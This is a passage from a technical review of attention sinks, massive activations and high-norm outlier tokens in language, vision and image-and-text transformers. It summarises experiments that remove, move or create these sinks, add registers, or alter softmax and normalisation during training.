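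Losing one token can do so much harm because softmax then spreads the sink's share of the attention over the remaining tokens. In the five-token example from the first section, removing a sink with a value of zero would make the idle head's output about a hundred times larger. Removing a broadcast sink would also cause damage, because every token would lose the shared update. The cache experiment therefore shows that these models depend on having the sink in the softmax, but it doesn't show whether the sink supplies anything useful.

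### Overwriting the massive activations

Sun, Chen and colleagues left the sink token in place and changed only its massive activations. They made the change once per run, at the layer where these activations first appear, then let the rest of the computation run as usual.

Sun, Chen and colleagues set the massive activations in Llama 2 7B and 13B to zero. Perplexity became infinite in the 7B model and rose from 4.88 to 5,729 in the 13B model, and average accuracy on five benchmarks fell from about 70 percent to 37 percent. Zeroing the same number of typical activations had no effect. When they instead replaced the massive activations with their averages over 100 other texts, the 7B model's perplexity stayed at 5.47 and its accuracy changed by 0.01 percentage points. They concluded that massive activations work as biases, constants that the model needs but that carry no information about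 the input.

Replacing the massive values with their averages was a mild change. In the 7B model, the largest value averages 2,557 with a standard deviation of 141, and RMSNorm removes most of that variation. Zeroing the massive values does much more than delete a constant. Without them, RMSNorm scales the token's other channels back up to ordinary size, so the token gets a new key and value in every later layer. It may stop attracting attention and also start contributing content that later layers never received from it in training. We can't tell from the collapse which of these changes does the harm.

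*A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) repeated both tests on a much wider range of models, with the BOS token in place. The table gives some of the resulting perplexities on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles.

| Model | Original | Massive activations set to zero | Set to their mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 5.13 | 8,977 | 5.13 |
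| Llama 3.2 3B | 7.26 | 18,441 | 7.26 |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 4.99 | 26,200,000 | 4.99 |
| Falcon 7B | 10.89 | 109.65 | 10.89 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 8.05 | 101.73 | 8.05 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 6.38 | 7.09 | 6.38 |
| Falcon 2 11B | 4.91 | 5.28 | 4.91 |
| Phi-4 14B | 6.08 | 6.23 | 6.08 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 5.49 | 5.52 | 5.49 |

The finding that the exact values of massive activations don't matter holds up well, but the finding that models need these activations does not generalize, since the last four models in the table lose little or nothing without them. Size does not explain the difference. Perplexity rises from 6.88 to 172 in Gemma 3 4B, but the 1B and 12B versions are nearly unaffected. Owen and colleagues found only a weak pattern, in which the most affected models tend to have massive activations that jump up in the first layers, stay flat, and drop sharply at the end. Gemma 7B is an exception. Perplexity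 alone also doesn't show whether the robust models kept their sinks after the zeroing or worked without them.

Some recent methods use milder edits to steer models. According to *BOS Summary* (2026), some rescale the attention each head gives to the first token, while others save computation by skipping heads where the sink receives nearly all the attention, which makes sense only if those heads contribute little. *BOS Summary* instead modifies one sink position to influence the tokens that attend to it, which requires the sink to pass information to them.

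### Depending on a sink without needing one

If removing or moving the sink makes a trained model collapse, that model depends on the sink. This does not show that every transformer needs one, because training adapts all the other weights to whatever mechanism the model develops. Finding out whether a differently designed model would need a sink requires training that model.

Sun, Chen and colleagues tried this with GPT-2, a small early language model from OpenAI. They gave every head an additional key $k'$ and value $v'$, which are learned weights and do not belong to any token:

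$$\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{Q\,[K^\top\;\;k']}{\sqrt d}\right)\begin{bmatrix}V\\ v'^\top\end{bmatrix}$$

A head can now put its spare attention on $k'$, and $v'$ gives it a constant to add if it needs one. This model performed as well as a standard GPT-2 and developed no massive activations. A third GPT-2, which had a dedicated sink token at the start of every text, performed equally well but still developed them. This is probably because a sink token passes through the layers like any other token, so the model still has to give it a distinctive key in each head, whereas training can set $k'$ directly. GPT-2 evidently does not need massive activations, but it may still need a place for spare attention, since the extra key and value do much the same job as a sink.

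The small models that Xiao and colleagues trained show that the strength of a dependence says little about need. They trained three models of 160 million parameters: a standard one, one with a learnable sink token at the start of every text, and one with a modified softmax. The modification adds 1 to the denominator, which is equivalent to adding a token whose key and value are both zero. With the first four tokens in the cache, all three had a perplexity of about 18. Without them, it rose to 28 in the standard model, 1,235 in the model with the sink token, and 29,214 in the model with the modified softmax. The models predict text equally well, but the standard model, which had no substitute for a sink, is by far the least fragile. (The figures come from one test text.)

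The result for the modified softmax is surprising because its weights on real tokens don't have to sum to one. The model evidently learned to rely on the first tokens anyway.

### Creating a sink at the sixteenth token

Kiya, Ohashi and colleagues (2026) studied why sinks form at the first token, which deleting a sink can't explain. In *It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks*, they tried to give a token in the middle of a text the properties of the first one. The first token differs from the others in that it is often the BOS token, has the first positional encoding, and can attend only to itself because of the causal mask.

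To test the last of these, they took 64-token texts without BOS and made the sixteenth token put all its attention on itself, while all other tokens attended as usual. They then computed the sink ratio for the sixteenth position, using the usual threshold of 0.3 and averaging the attention it received from itself and all later tokens.

| Model | No intervention | Self-attention forced in all layers | In the first three layers only | In the first layer only |
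|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.7% | 84.0% | 77.2% | 2.4% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.1% | 74.2% | 66.7% | 13.1% |
| Qwen2 7B | 0% | 50.9% | 47.4% | 0.4% |
| Pythia 1B | 0% | 47.0% | 43.0% | 44.4% |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 3.7% | 15.1% | 14.0% | 13.9% |

The sixteenth token became a sink and developed massive activations in all five models, though both effects were weaker in Mistral. The forced attention alone does not produce these numbers, since it contributes only one of the 49 weights in each average, and forcing it in three middle or three late layers had practically no effect. Self-attention matters only in the early layers, which fits the amplification pathway from the previous section. The same intervention also worked at the eighth and thirty-second positions.

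The original sink remained alongside the new one. In Llama 2 7B, the first token still passed the 0.3 threshold in 92 percent of heads. But at a threshold of 0.5, the share of heads in which it passed fell from 88 to 54 percent, and the new sink passed in only 1 percent. The two tokens apparently split the spare attention.

Kiya and colleagues argue that the important factor is what self-attention does to the token's output, a state they call value non-mixing. A token is in the non-mixing state if every value vector it gives weight to is identical to its own:

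$$v_j = v_i \;\text{ for all } j \le i \text{ with } A_{ij} > 0 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \sum_j A_{ij}\,v_j = v_i$$

The output is then the token's own value, whatever the attention weights. This always happens when a token attends only to itself, and also when a prompt repeats a single token. A repeated-token prompt can therefore test whether the unmixed output is enough even when attention spreads over many positions.

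In Llama 3.2 3B, a uniform prompt of this kind produced massive activations at every position. Attention spread across all of them, and the first token's sink ratio was zero, consistent with an earlier finding by Gu and colleagues. Inserting one different token makes the tokens after it mix two kinds of values. When the different token was third, for example, only the first two positions kept their massive activations, and the sink returned. With the different token in first, second or third place, the first token's sink ratio was 68 to 80 percent in Llama 2 7B, 69 to 80 percent in Llama 3.2 3B, 42 to 55 percent in Qwen2 7B, 7 to 16 percent in Mistral, and below 1 percent in Pythia.

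The Pythia results are a problem for this explanation because forcing self-attention worked well there, but repeating tokens hardly worked. In the two Llama models and Qwen2, both tests show that an unmixed output in the early layers is enough to create a sink on most tokens, but not that every sink arises this way. Kiya and colleagues did not test the sinks that form naturally in the middle of a text.

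Kiya and colleagues also tested whether the sink depends on positional encoding. All five models use rotary position embedding (RoPE), which rotates each query and key by an angle set by its position, so that the score between two tokens depends on the distance between them. The researchers gave the first token's key the rotation of a randomly chosen later position. The sink ratio changed by less than 3 percentage points in every model except Mistral, where it rose from 3 to 15 percent. So the sink does not depend on the first key having the first position's rotation. The researchers left the queries unchanged, so the test does not rule out every effect of RoPE.

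### Do sinks follow the position or the token?

Xiao and colleagues found that line breaks worked as sinks, and took this as evidence that sinks depend on absolute position. Other researchers have since studied the first position separately from the BOS token that usually occupies it, and they disagree about which matters.

Kiya and colleagues swapped the BOS token with the sixteenth token of each text. In Llama 2 7B, both positions then had sinks. The sink ratio was 76 percent for BOS at its new position and 92 percent for the ordinary word now in first place, compared with 93 percent for BOS before the swap. In Llama 3.2 3B, the ratio was 43 percent at the new position and 89 percent at the first. In Mistral, the sink mostly moved with BOS. The ratio at the first position fell from 98 to 17 percent, and BOS had 64 percent at its new position. They concluded that the token and the position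 each contribute to the sink.

Ruscio, Nanni and Silvestri (2026), in *Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?*, conclude that sinks are anchored to a token. They score each position by the highest average attention that any single head in a layer gives it. When they moved BOS to the ninth position, that position scored 0.92 in Llama 3.2 1B and 0.94 in Mistral 7B v0.3. When they replaced BOS with a random uncommon token, the first position scored below 0.05 in Llama and below 0.40 in Mistral. Qwen2.5 3B has no BOS token, and they describe its sink at the first position as a fallback for when there is no other candidate token.

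Their own numbers only partly support this. In Llama, the first position still scored 0.59 after BOS had moved away, which is a strong sink without the token that supposedly anchors it. In Mistral, the first position scored only 0.27 with BOS in place, so a score below 0.40 after the replacement is no evidence of suppression. (The 0.27 is also hard to reconcile with the 98 percent that Kiya and colleagues measured in the same model.)

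The strongest evidence for their view is the score below 0.05 for a random token in Llama. This conflicts with the results in the previous section, where nearly any token in first position developed massive activations in Llama models, and Llama 3.1 8B kept most of its sinks without BOS. A score for one layer can also be low when other layers have strong sinks.

A token can probably become a sink in two ways. Any token can become one by being first and attending only to itself, and BOS can also become one in the middle of a text, presumably because of its embedding. The Llama models show both mechanisms, Qwen models show the first, and Mistral shows mainly the second, which would explain why forced self-attention had so little effect in Mistral.

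Models without RoPE can work differently, and in GPT-2 the positional encoding does drive the sink. GPT-2 adds a learned position vector to each token's embedding, so every later computation can use the position directly. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (2026) reports that removing the first position's vector cut attention on the first token to 3 percent of its normal level, while blanking out the BOS token left the sink intact.

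Ruscio and colleagues also tested whether sinks collect information about the text. They trained a classifier to identify which of four topics a text was about from the vector at a single position. At the positions with the strongest sinks, it was right 22 percent of the time, slightly below chance. This was inevitable for the first token, which cannot attend to later tokens and so cannot hold a summary of the text.

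A sink can still pass on information about its token's identity. In two sink heads of Qwen2.5 3B, the identity of the first token explained 91 and 86 percent of the variation in the main component of the head's output. But the test prompts differed only in their first token, so all of the variation had to come from that token. The percentages don't show how large the variation was, or whether the model uses it.

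### Why long runs of one token disturb a model

Language models asked to repeat a word many times often drift into unrelated text. *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models* (Yona, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) traces this to how a model detects its first token. In the first attention layer of Llama 2 7B, a token's query and key are nearly perpendicular, so heads attend more to other tokens than to the token itself. The first token can attend only to itself, so its output contains only its own value, which marks it as first. A token late in a long run of copies can attend to many others, but nearly all of them have the same value as its own, so its output is almost the same as the first token's.

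Yona and colleagues prove that the resemblance becomes exact in the limit. Take $k$ tokens of ordinary text followed by $n$ copies of one token, and suppose that no attention score exceeds $B$ in size. The share of the last copy's attention that goes to the ordinary text is then at most

$$\frac{k\,e^{B}}{n\,e^{-B}} = \frac{k}{n}\,e^{2B}$$

which approaches zero as $n$ grows. With equal scores, ten ordinary tokens and 500 copies, the share is about 2 percent. RoPE does not prevent this, because it rotates queries and keys but leaves values alone. The argument carries over from layer to layer, so the last copy's vector converges to the one the token would have if it were the entire input.

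When a token is repeated several hundred to several thousand times, depending on the model, the last copies develop vectors with about the same norm as the BOS token's. These copies then attract attention as if each were the first token. Yona and colleagues found one or two feed-forward units responsible for these high norms in each of four Llama and Mistral models. Setting the units to zero reduced the norms of both the BOS token and the repeated tokens, so the same units produce the high norms in both cases.

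This convergence may also explain the odd result for Pythia in the tests by Kiya and colleagues. Their prompts contained one different token among many copies, so the later copies drifted back toward the unmixed state and could compete with the first token. The effect should be weaker in short prompts, and the data fit: with the different token in first place, Pythia's sink ratio was 62 percent in prompts of 16 tokens and below 1 percent in prompts of 64. (Part of that drop comes from the fixed threshold, which is easier to pass in short prompts.)

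Yona and colleagues corrected the fault by holding one of the responsible units at its ordinary level for every token after the first. The first token kept its sink, and the models no longer drifted when repeating a word. In three models, scores on five standard benchmarks changed by between −1.8 and +1.0 percentage points. Llama 2 7B normally has a second set of massive activations at the first period or line break. If the same unit also produces those, the correction removed them with almost no loss of performance, and the model depends much more on the sink at its first token than on the later one.

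This explanation is still incomplete. Repeating "Another", "bit" or "dust" did not turn those tokens into sinks in Llama 2 7B, even though almost any token develops massive activations in that model when it comes first. A limit theorem does not give the rate at which a particular token converges, and Yona and colleagues suspect that other factors are involved. They also found the perpendicular queries and keys of the first layer only in Llama 2, so other models must detect their first token differently.

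## High-norm tokens in vision and image-and-text models

A vision transformer cuts an image into small squares, called patches, and treats each one as a token. With patches 14 pixels wide, an image of 224 by 224 pixels becomes a grid of 16 by 16, or 256 tokens. A linear map turns the pixels of each patch into a vector, and the model adds a position vector that marks the patch's place in the grid. Most models also add a class token, CLS, which starts out the same for every image and whose final vector is used as a summary of the image.

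Vision transformers usually have no causal mask, so the top-left patch attends to all tokens, like any other patch, whereas a language model's first token can attend only to itself. If the causal mask were the only cause of sinks, vision transformers should not have any.

### Outlier patches in DINOv2

Darcet and colleagues started from a problem with DINOv2, the successor to DINO, an image model trained without labels. DINO's attention maps outline the objects in a picture, and a program called LOST uses DINO's features to find objects. DINOv2 is better on most tasks, but it did poorly with LOST, and its attention maps had bright spots scattered over the background.

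These spots were the high-norm tokens, the roughly 2 percent of patches whose vectors are about ten times longer than the rest. In the largest DINOv2 model, they separated from the other patches around layer 15 of 40 and appeared only after the first third of training. Only the three largest of six DINOv2 sizes had them. Model size alone does not explain the outliers, since OpenCLIP, which learns to match images with captions, and DeiT-III, which learns from labeled images, had them even in a smaller size. The original DINO had none. Darcet and colleagues could not determine which aspects of training cause them.

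"Vision Transformers Need Registers" compared each patch with its four neighbors right after the first linear map, before any attention, to see which patches become outliers. Those that later became outliers were unusually similar to their neighbors, as patches of sky or wall are. They were also more common near the image border, where photographs tend to show background.

A token's position also has some influence on whether it becomes an outlier. In the official DINOv2 model, the outliers' positions formed vertical stripes. Darcet and colleagues traced the stripes to the training code, which shrank the grid of position vectors from 16 by 16 to 7 by 7 without smoothing. With smoothing, the stripes disappeared but the outliers remained.

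### What the outlier patches contain

Darcet and colleagues trained linear classifiers, known as probes, on the vectors of single patches. A probe identified a patch's position 41.7 percent of the time from an ordinary patch, but only 22.8 percent of the time from an outlier. Pixel reconstruction was also less accurate from outliers. Outliers gave better results when the task was to classify the whole image. A probe identified the type of aircraft in a photograph with 79.1 percent accuracy from one outlier and 17.1 percent from one ordinary patch. On ImageNet, a large set of everyday photographs, the gap was much smaller, at 69.0 against 65.8 percent.

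They concluded that the model recognizes redundant patches, discards their local content, and uses their tokens to store, process and retrieve information about the whole image. The probes support the claims about redundancy, discarded content and storage, but they don't show that other tokens retrieve the information. The storage results also vary more in other models. Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues repeated the probes on six models in *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?*, treating the 2 percent of tokens with the largest norms in each model as outliers. The table shows the accuracy of their probes.

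| Model | Position, ordinary patch | Position, outlier | ImageNet class, ordinary patch | ImageNet class, outlier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2-G | 45.5% | 7.6% | 50.0% | 68.3% |
| DINOv2-S | 28.1% | 19.2% | 55.6% | 57.0% |
| DeiT3-M | 7.5% | 7.1% | 69.2% | 79.0% |
| OpenCLIP-B | 6.8% | 8.2% | 59.2% | 69.5% |
| Swin-S | 19.4% | 13.4% | 74.1% | 76.2% |
| PVT-b2 | 37.8% | 100% | 69.3% | 63.5% |

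The advantage in classification appears in all three standard vision transformers that have clear outliers (DINOv2-S has none), but the loss of position information varies. It is very large in DINOv2-G, negligible in DeiT3-M, and slightly reversed in OpenCLIP-B, where position is hard to predict even from ordinary patches. Pixel reconstruction errors are larger for outliers in all four standard models.

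Swin and PVT, which process the image at several resolutions, behave differently. In PVT-b2, a probe predicts the outliers' positions perfectly, and the outliers are worse for classification. A probe would also get a perfect score if the outliers always occurred in the same place.

Baxevanakis and colleagues also found that DINOv2-L had bright spots in its attention maps without matching high norms in its output. They concluded that a token can attract a lot of attention without being high-norm. That is true in general, but these tokens may have had high norms before the last layer. *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers*, by Jiang, Dravid and colleagues, reports clear outliers inside DINOv2-L. The largest norms drop in the last layer, so they are hard to detect in the output. Llama models likewise cancel their massive activations near the last layer.

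### Training with registers

Darcet and colleagues accepted that a model may need somewhere to do this work, but objected to it using patches. Their registers start from learned vectors with no image content and pass through all layers like other tokens. The model discards them at the end.

Darcet and colleagues trained DINOv2, OpenCLIP and DeiT-III with and without four registers. With registers, the high-norm patches disappeared in all three models. In DINOv2, the high norms and the information in those patches moved to the registers. On the aircraft test, an outlier patch from a DINOv2 model without registers scored 73.3 percent, and the register from a model with only one scored 71.1 percent. *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* likewise describes registers as moving sink computation rather than removing it.

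Adding registers improved general performance only slightly. DINOv2's ImageNet accuracy rose from 84.3 to 84.8 percent, and its score for labeling every pixel in an image rose from 46.6 to 47.9, while DeiT-III and OpenCLIP hardly changed on these two tests. One register was enough to remove the artifacts from the attention maps. Four registers add less than 2 percent to the computation. *ViT-5* (2026), a recent vision transformer design, includes four by default.

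Registers improved object discovery far more. The discovery method, LOST, compares the patches with one another, starts from the patch that resembles the fewest others, and grows a region from it. A few background patches with unusual vectors can easily mislead it. On the VOC 2007 test images, registers raised the share of correctly located objects from 35.3 to 55.4 percent for DINOv2 and from 11.7 to 27.1 percent for DeiT-III.

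For OpenCLIP, the share fell from 38.8 to 37.1 percent. Darcet and colleagues ran LOST on this model's value vectors, where the outliers were barely visible even without registers. They suggest that the value matrix maps the outliers' distinctive component to zero. If so, OpenCLIP's outliers resemble no-op sinks at that layer, although probes can still predict the image's class from them.

Clean-looking attention maps can score worse on some measures. When Jiang and colleagues used DINOv2's attention maps to separate objects from background, the version trained with registers classified more pixels correctly than the original (91.4 against 87.6 percent), but its average overlap with the true regions was lower (33.9 against 38.3 percent).

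### Creating and moving the outliers

Jiang and colleagues traced the outliers to the feed-forward blocks, as other researchers had done for massive activations in language models. In a small OpenCLIP model, the outliers appear after the feed-forward block of layer 6, and fewer than ten of that block's units are highly active at the outlier patches across images. In DINOv2-L, the same happens at layer 17 with fewer than 25 units. Jiang and colleagues call these units register neurons. In OpenCLIP, these neurons' output weights are unusually large in a few fixed channels.

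These units control where the outliers form. For each one, Jiang and colleagues took its highest activation anywhere in the image, copied it to a chosen patch, and set the unit to zero everywhere else. The chosen patch became high-norm and drew attention from the CLS token, and the original outliers disappeared. The same intervention on randomly chosen units had no such effect, even with equally high activations.

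The same edit can move the outliers out of the image. Jiang and colleagues appended one token of zeros to a trained model and moved the activations there. This "test-time register" gives almost the same benefit as trained registers, without retraining. Object discovery with DINOv2-L on VOC 2007 rose from 32.2 to 53.8 percent, compared with 56.2 percent for trained registers, and ImageNet accuracy stayed at 86.3 percent. The model still depends on having outliers somewhere. When they silenced the units without providing another place for the outliers, the small OpenCLIP model's ImageNet accuracy dropped by about 20 percent.

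Moving outliers onto chosen patches also tests what happens to the patches' content. CLIP, the OpenAI model that OpenCLIP reproduces, often misclassifies an object if someone writes another object's name on it. In a set of about 1,000 such images, the text caused misclassification 50.5 percent of the time. Moving the outliers onto the text reduced this to 7.5 percent, about the same as painting over the text (7.6 percent). This suggests that becoming an outlier erases a patch's local content, and it is stronger evidence than the probes because the model's answers change.

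It is unclear whether the information about the whole image in these tokens matters for how the model works. A test-time register starts as zeros, but a probe can predict the ImageNet class from it with 84.5 percent accuracy, the same as from a natural outlier. Jiang and colleagues attribute the register's effect on attention mainly to its few large activations. Splitting the activations among five registers barely changed the updates the other tokens received in the last layer (cosine similarity 0.985), which suggests that the registers mostly supply a constant.

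The two findings are compatible because normalization shrinks the ordinary channels of a high-norm token without deleting them. If a patch's vector is ten times longer than usual, these channels shrink only about tenfold, so attention could still pass their content to other tokens. Finding out whether it does would require intervening on that content.

### Dormant tokens that replace a masked sink

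In *Artifacts and Attention Sinks*, Lu, Liao and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when a model loses its usual sinks. A large CLIP model normally has two or three massive tokens per image, which become sinks in layers 11 to 13. Lu and colleagues masked the strongest one from layer 9 onward and reran the layers up to 13. Another patch, which had not previously been massive, then became massive and acted as a sink. They repeated this until CLS attended to no remaining patch more than to itself. The replacements appeared in a rough order, each becoming massive only after enough of the earlier ones had been masked.

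This result is compatible with the 20 percent loss after silencing the register neurons. Masking a token leaves those neurons intact, so they can create an outlier at another token, whereas silencing them prevents any patch from becoming an outlier. This difference also helps explain why dropping the first tokens from a language model's cache does so much damage. The model has already computed the keys and values of the remaining tokens, so none of them can become a replacement.

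Lu and colleagues propose that existing sinks suppress the other candidates through attention. They also observe that the massive tokens attend strongly to themselves and to CLS in layers 9 and 10, just before they become sinks. In language models, forcing a token to attend only to itself in the early layers is enough to make it a sink. Vision transformers may reach a similar state through learned attention, although the CLIP patches still mix their own values with those of CLS.

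### Visual sinks in models that read images and text

Models that answer questions about images usually combine a vision transformer, called the encoder, with a language model. The encoder turns the image into patch vectors, a small network called the projector converts them into a form the language model accepts, and the language model processes them alongside the text tokens. A sink on an image token could therefore form in either the encoder or the language model.

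Kang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *See What You Are Told*, studied LLaVA-1.5-7B, which uses Llama 2 7B as its language model. Each word should mainly attend to the matching part of the image, but some image tokens received a lot of attention whatever the word was. These tokens had massive activations in channels 1415 and 2533, the same channels as the BOS token. Kang and colleagues measured this with

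$$\phi(x) = \max_{k\in\{1415,\,2533\}} \frac{|x_k|}{\sqrt{\tfrac1d\sum_{j} x_j^2}}$$

and counted a token as a visual sink if $\phi(x)$ was at least 20. With 4,096 channels, a value of 20 means that one channel holds about 10 percent of the vector's squared length.

Masking the visual sinks did not noticeably harm the model's answers. Kang and colleagues concluded that these tokens are unnecessary, and improved results on several benchmarks by redirecting attention from them to the rest of the image. But BOS was still available to absorb spare attention, so the test shows only that the model does not need its additional sinks. *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen* (2026) reports an edit that moves the visual sinks' share of attention to the text's own sink, which fits this reading.

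Researchers disagree about whether visual sinks come from the encoder or the language model. Jiang and colleagues found that high-norm patches in an encoder also attracted attention in the language model it fed, Llama 3 8B. Adding a test-time register to the encoder removed these high-attention spots, while the average score on eight benchmarks stayed at 46.2. *What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?* (2026) reports instead that language models largely ignore the encoder's high-norm tokens. In that study, tokens became sinks only after layer 2 of the language model, but the ones that did were already nearly identical across images when they entered the model.

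*Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen* found that visual sinks receive 2 percent of the attention within the image in InternVL3-8B and 24 percent in InternVL3.5-8B. The two models have the same encoder, but the first uses the language model Qwen2.5 and the second uses Qwen3. They may also differ in how their developers trained them. The language model is not the only influence on this share, since it falls from 66 percent in Qwen3-VL-8B to 12 percent in the 2B version.

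These findings fit together if the encoder and projector determine which image tokens stand out, and the language model determines whether they become sinks. An image token whose vector lies near the trigger direction of Llama 2 7B should activate the feed-forward block of layer 2 just as a first token does. An encoder outlier would then become a sink in only some combinations of models. No one seems to have tested this directly.

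An encoder's outliers may be useful even if they don't become sinks in the language model. *To Sink or Not to Sink* (2025) argues that they carry important information about the whole image, and reports that repositioning them in the language model's input improves results. Visual sinks also vary with depth. According to *SAGE* (2026), attention in the early and last layers of the language model falls on nearly the same image regions whatever the prompt, while in the middle layers it depends on the question.

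### Writing information into the first token

If many tokens attend to the first token anyway, it could carry something useful. Zhu, Zare Zade and colleagues, in *BOS Summary*, tried this without retraining. While the model reads the prompt, they change the causal mask in one layer so that the BOS token can attend to every token of the image and the question:

$$M_{1,j} = 0 \;\text{ for all } j, \qquad o_1 = \sum_j A_{1,j}\,v_j$$

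All other tokens keep the usual mask. BOS now receives a weighted average of the whole prompt, which later tokens can access by attending to BOS.

After this edit, the BOS vector carried information about the prompt. Zhu and colleagues tried to match it to the right prompt among 500, where guessing would succeed 0.2 percent of the time. In the best layer, they succeeded for 68 percent of prompts in Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 97 percent in Qwen3-VL-8B. Attention to BOS also fell in every model they analyzed, by 52 percentage points in Qwen3-VL-8B but only 2 in Llama 3.1 8B. This fits the finding that mixing values weakens a sink, although the size of the effect should depend on whether the edit comes before the massive activation forms.

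Average accuracy over four image benchmarks was 0.3 to 1.4 percentage points above the best alternative, with standard deviations of about one point, so the smaller gains could be noise. Zhu and colleagues also chose the layer separately for each model and benchmark, using a tenth of the data, whereas the ordinary step-by-step prompting they compared it with has no such setting to tune. Llama 3.1 8B gained more on text-only tasks, scoring 60.9 percent against 57.3 for the next-best method. OutRo, an earlier method for video and audio, also relaxes the mask, but this step alone gave little benefit. Zhu and colleagues' experiment shows that tokens can use information placed in the sink, but an unmodified BOS token cannot attend to the prompt, so it has no such information to pass on.

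### What recurs without a causal mask

Vision transformers form sinks without a causal mask, so the mask is not necessary for sinks. In causal language models, the mask still explains why the sink is usually the first token. In models without the mask, other kinds of tokens become sinks. In BERT it is the separator token, and *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* finds that in DINOv2 and OpenCLIP the main sink is CLS in the early layers and a few patches in the deeper ones. Like BOS, CLS and the separator start from the same vector in every input, which gives training a fixed target. Patches have no fixed starting vector, which may be why patch outliers form around the middle of the network, while Llama 2 7B creates its massive activations in the second layer.

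Outliers arise in much the same way in both kinds of model. A few feed-forward units add large values to fixed channels of a token, the token then attracts attention, and its norm drops again near the output. This suggests causes that both kinds of model share, such as softmax, the residual stream and normalization, but comparing trained models cannot separate their effects. These shared parts are not enough to produce outliers on their own, since the original DINO is also a softmax transformer and developed no high-norm patches.

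## Training models with altered attention or normalization

Researchers separate the effects of softmax, the residual stream and normalization by training a model from scratch with one part changed and everything else the same. If sinks or massive activations don't form, the original part was necessary for them, at least at that scale and with that training recipe.

### Attention weights that need not sum to one

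Gu and colleagues trained a series of Llama-style models with about 60 million parameters, not counting embeddings, on 5 billion tokens. With standard attention, 18.2 percent of heads had a sink at the first token, using the threshold of 0.3 and texts of 64 tokens. To vary the attention function, they wrote a head's output in a form that separates the similarity between two tokens from the normalization:

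$$o_i = \frac{1}{Z_i}\sum_{j\le i}\mathrm{sim}(q_i,k_j)\,v_j$$

Standard attention uses the exponential of the score as its similarity and divides it by $Z_i$, the sum of all similarities, so the weights sum to one. One alternative is to use the sigmoid, $1/(1+e^{-s})$, which turns each score $s$ into a number between 0 and 1, and to set $Z_i = 1$. The weight of one token then no longer depends on the scores of the others. For example, four scores of −5 give four weights of 0.0067, which sum to only 0.027, so the head adds almost nothing and doesn't need a sink.

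| Similarity | Weights divided by their sum | Sink ratio | Validation loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential (standard softmax) | Yes | 18.2% | 3.73 |
| Sigmoid | Yes | 30.2% | 3.74 |
| Sigmoid | No | 0.4% | 3.70 |
| ELU plus one, another positive function | No | 0.8% | 3.69 |
| Plain dot product, which can be negative | No | 0.0% | 3.99 |

The two sigmoid models differ only in whether the attention weights are divided by their sum, and only the model with the division developed sinks. The exponential is therefore not the cause. Massive activations also appeared in models whose attention weights were non-negative and summed to one, but not in models whose attention weights were independent of each other.

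Unnormalized weights have no fixed total, so Gu and colleagues divided them by their sum only to compute the sink ratio. For these models, the ratio measures how a head distributes its attention, regardless of the weights' total. Small weights alone therefore don't explain the low values, because a head with tiny weights would still count as having a sink if most of their total fell on the first token.

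The result also held at 1 billion parameters, where the sink ratio was 45.1 percent with softmax and 2.5 percent with the unnormalized sigmoid. The larger sigmoid model had no massive activations either.

Changes to other parts of the model had much less effect. The sink ratio was 20.4 percent without any positional encoding and 13.5 percent with post-norm. With post-norm, massive activations were visible only before each normalization rescaled the residual stream. Adding an extra key with its value fixed at zero moved the sink from the first token to that key, but this did not happen when the fixed value was a vector with a large norm.

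### The mask and the position of the sink

The causal mask affects where the sink forms more than whether one forms. Kaul, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *From Attention to Activation*, trained a GPT-2 model in which the first ten tokens could all attend to each other. One token still received most of the attention, but it was the fifth rather than the first.

In a similar experiment, Gu and colleagues treated the first five tokens as a prefix. These tokens could attend to each other, and the model did not have to predict them. The sink formed on one of the five, not always the first, and the massive activation appeared at the same token.

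They also trained models in which each token could attend only to a window of recent tokens. The sink formed on the first token of the text, but not on the first token of each later window. The first token of a later window has attended to tokens before it, so it carries a mixture of values. This fits the finding by Kiya and colleagues that an unmixed value makes a token a sink. With a small enough window, no sink formed.

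The training text also affects where the sink forms. When Gu and colleagues replaced the first token of every training sequence with a random one, the sink stayed on the first token and grew slightly stronger. When they replaced the first two, it mostly moved to the second token, with a sink ratio of 14.1 percent there and 2.0 percent at the first. The causal mask alone cannot explain this move, because the first token is still the only one that can attend to nothing but itself.

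### Clipping small weights to zero

In *Quantizable Transformers* (2023), Bondarenko, Nagel and Blankevoort wanted to store activations as 8-bit numbers, which works badly when a few values are far larger than the rest. They traced these outliers to attention heads learning to leave a token unchanged. In BERT, more than 97 percent of the outliers they recorded in two late layers occurred at separators, periods and commas. The heads they plotted put most of their attention on these tokens, whose value vectors were small.

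One explanation for the size of the outliers is that softmax never gives a weight of exactly zero. A head can bring the other tokens' weights closer to zero only by increasing the gap between the sink's score and theirs. Normalization limits the size of the attention block's input, so the preceding feed-forward block has to produce an even larger value to increase the gap. Since the weights never reach zero, training keeps favoring a larger gap.

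Bondarenko and colleagues tested this by stretching the softmax weights slightly and cutting off whatever fell outside the range from 0 to 1:

$$w = \mathrm{clip}\big((\zeta-\gamma)\,\mathrm{softmax}(s)+\gamma,\;0,\;1\big), \qquad \zeta\ge 1,\ \gamma\le 0$$

A negative $\gamma$ turns small weights into exact zeros, and a $\zeta$ above 1 turns large weights into exact ones. Clipped weights pass no gradient back, so they don't push the scores further apart.

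A standard BERT model with 109 million parameters had a largest activation of 735 and a perplexity of 4.49. The same model trained with clipping at $\gamma=-0.03$ and $\zeta=1$ had a largest activation of 20 and a perplexity of 4.41. Converting to 8 bits raised the standard model's perplexity to about 1,300, but the clipped model's only to 4.55. Clipping that let attention weights reach exactly one but not zero did not help, and the largest activation was 741.

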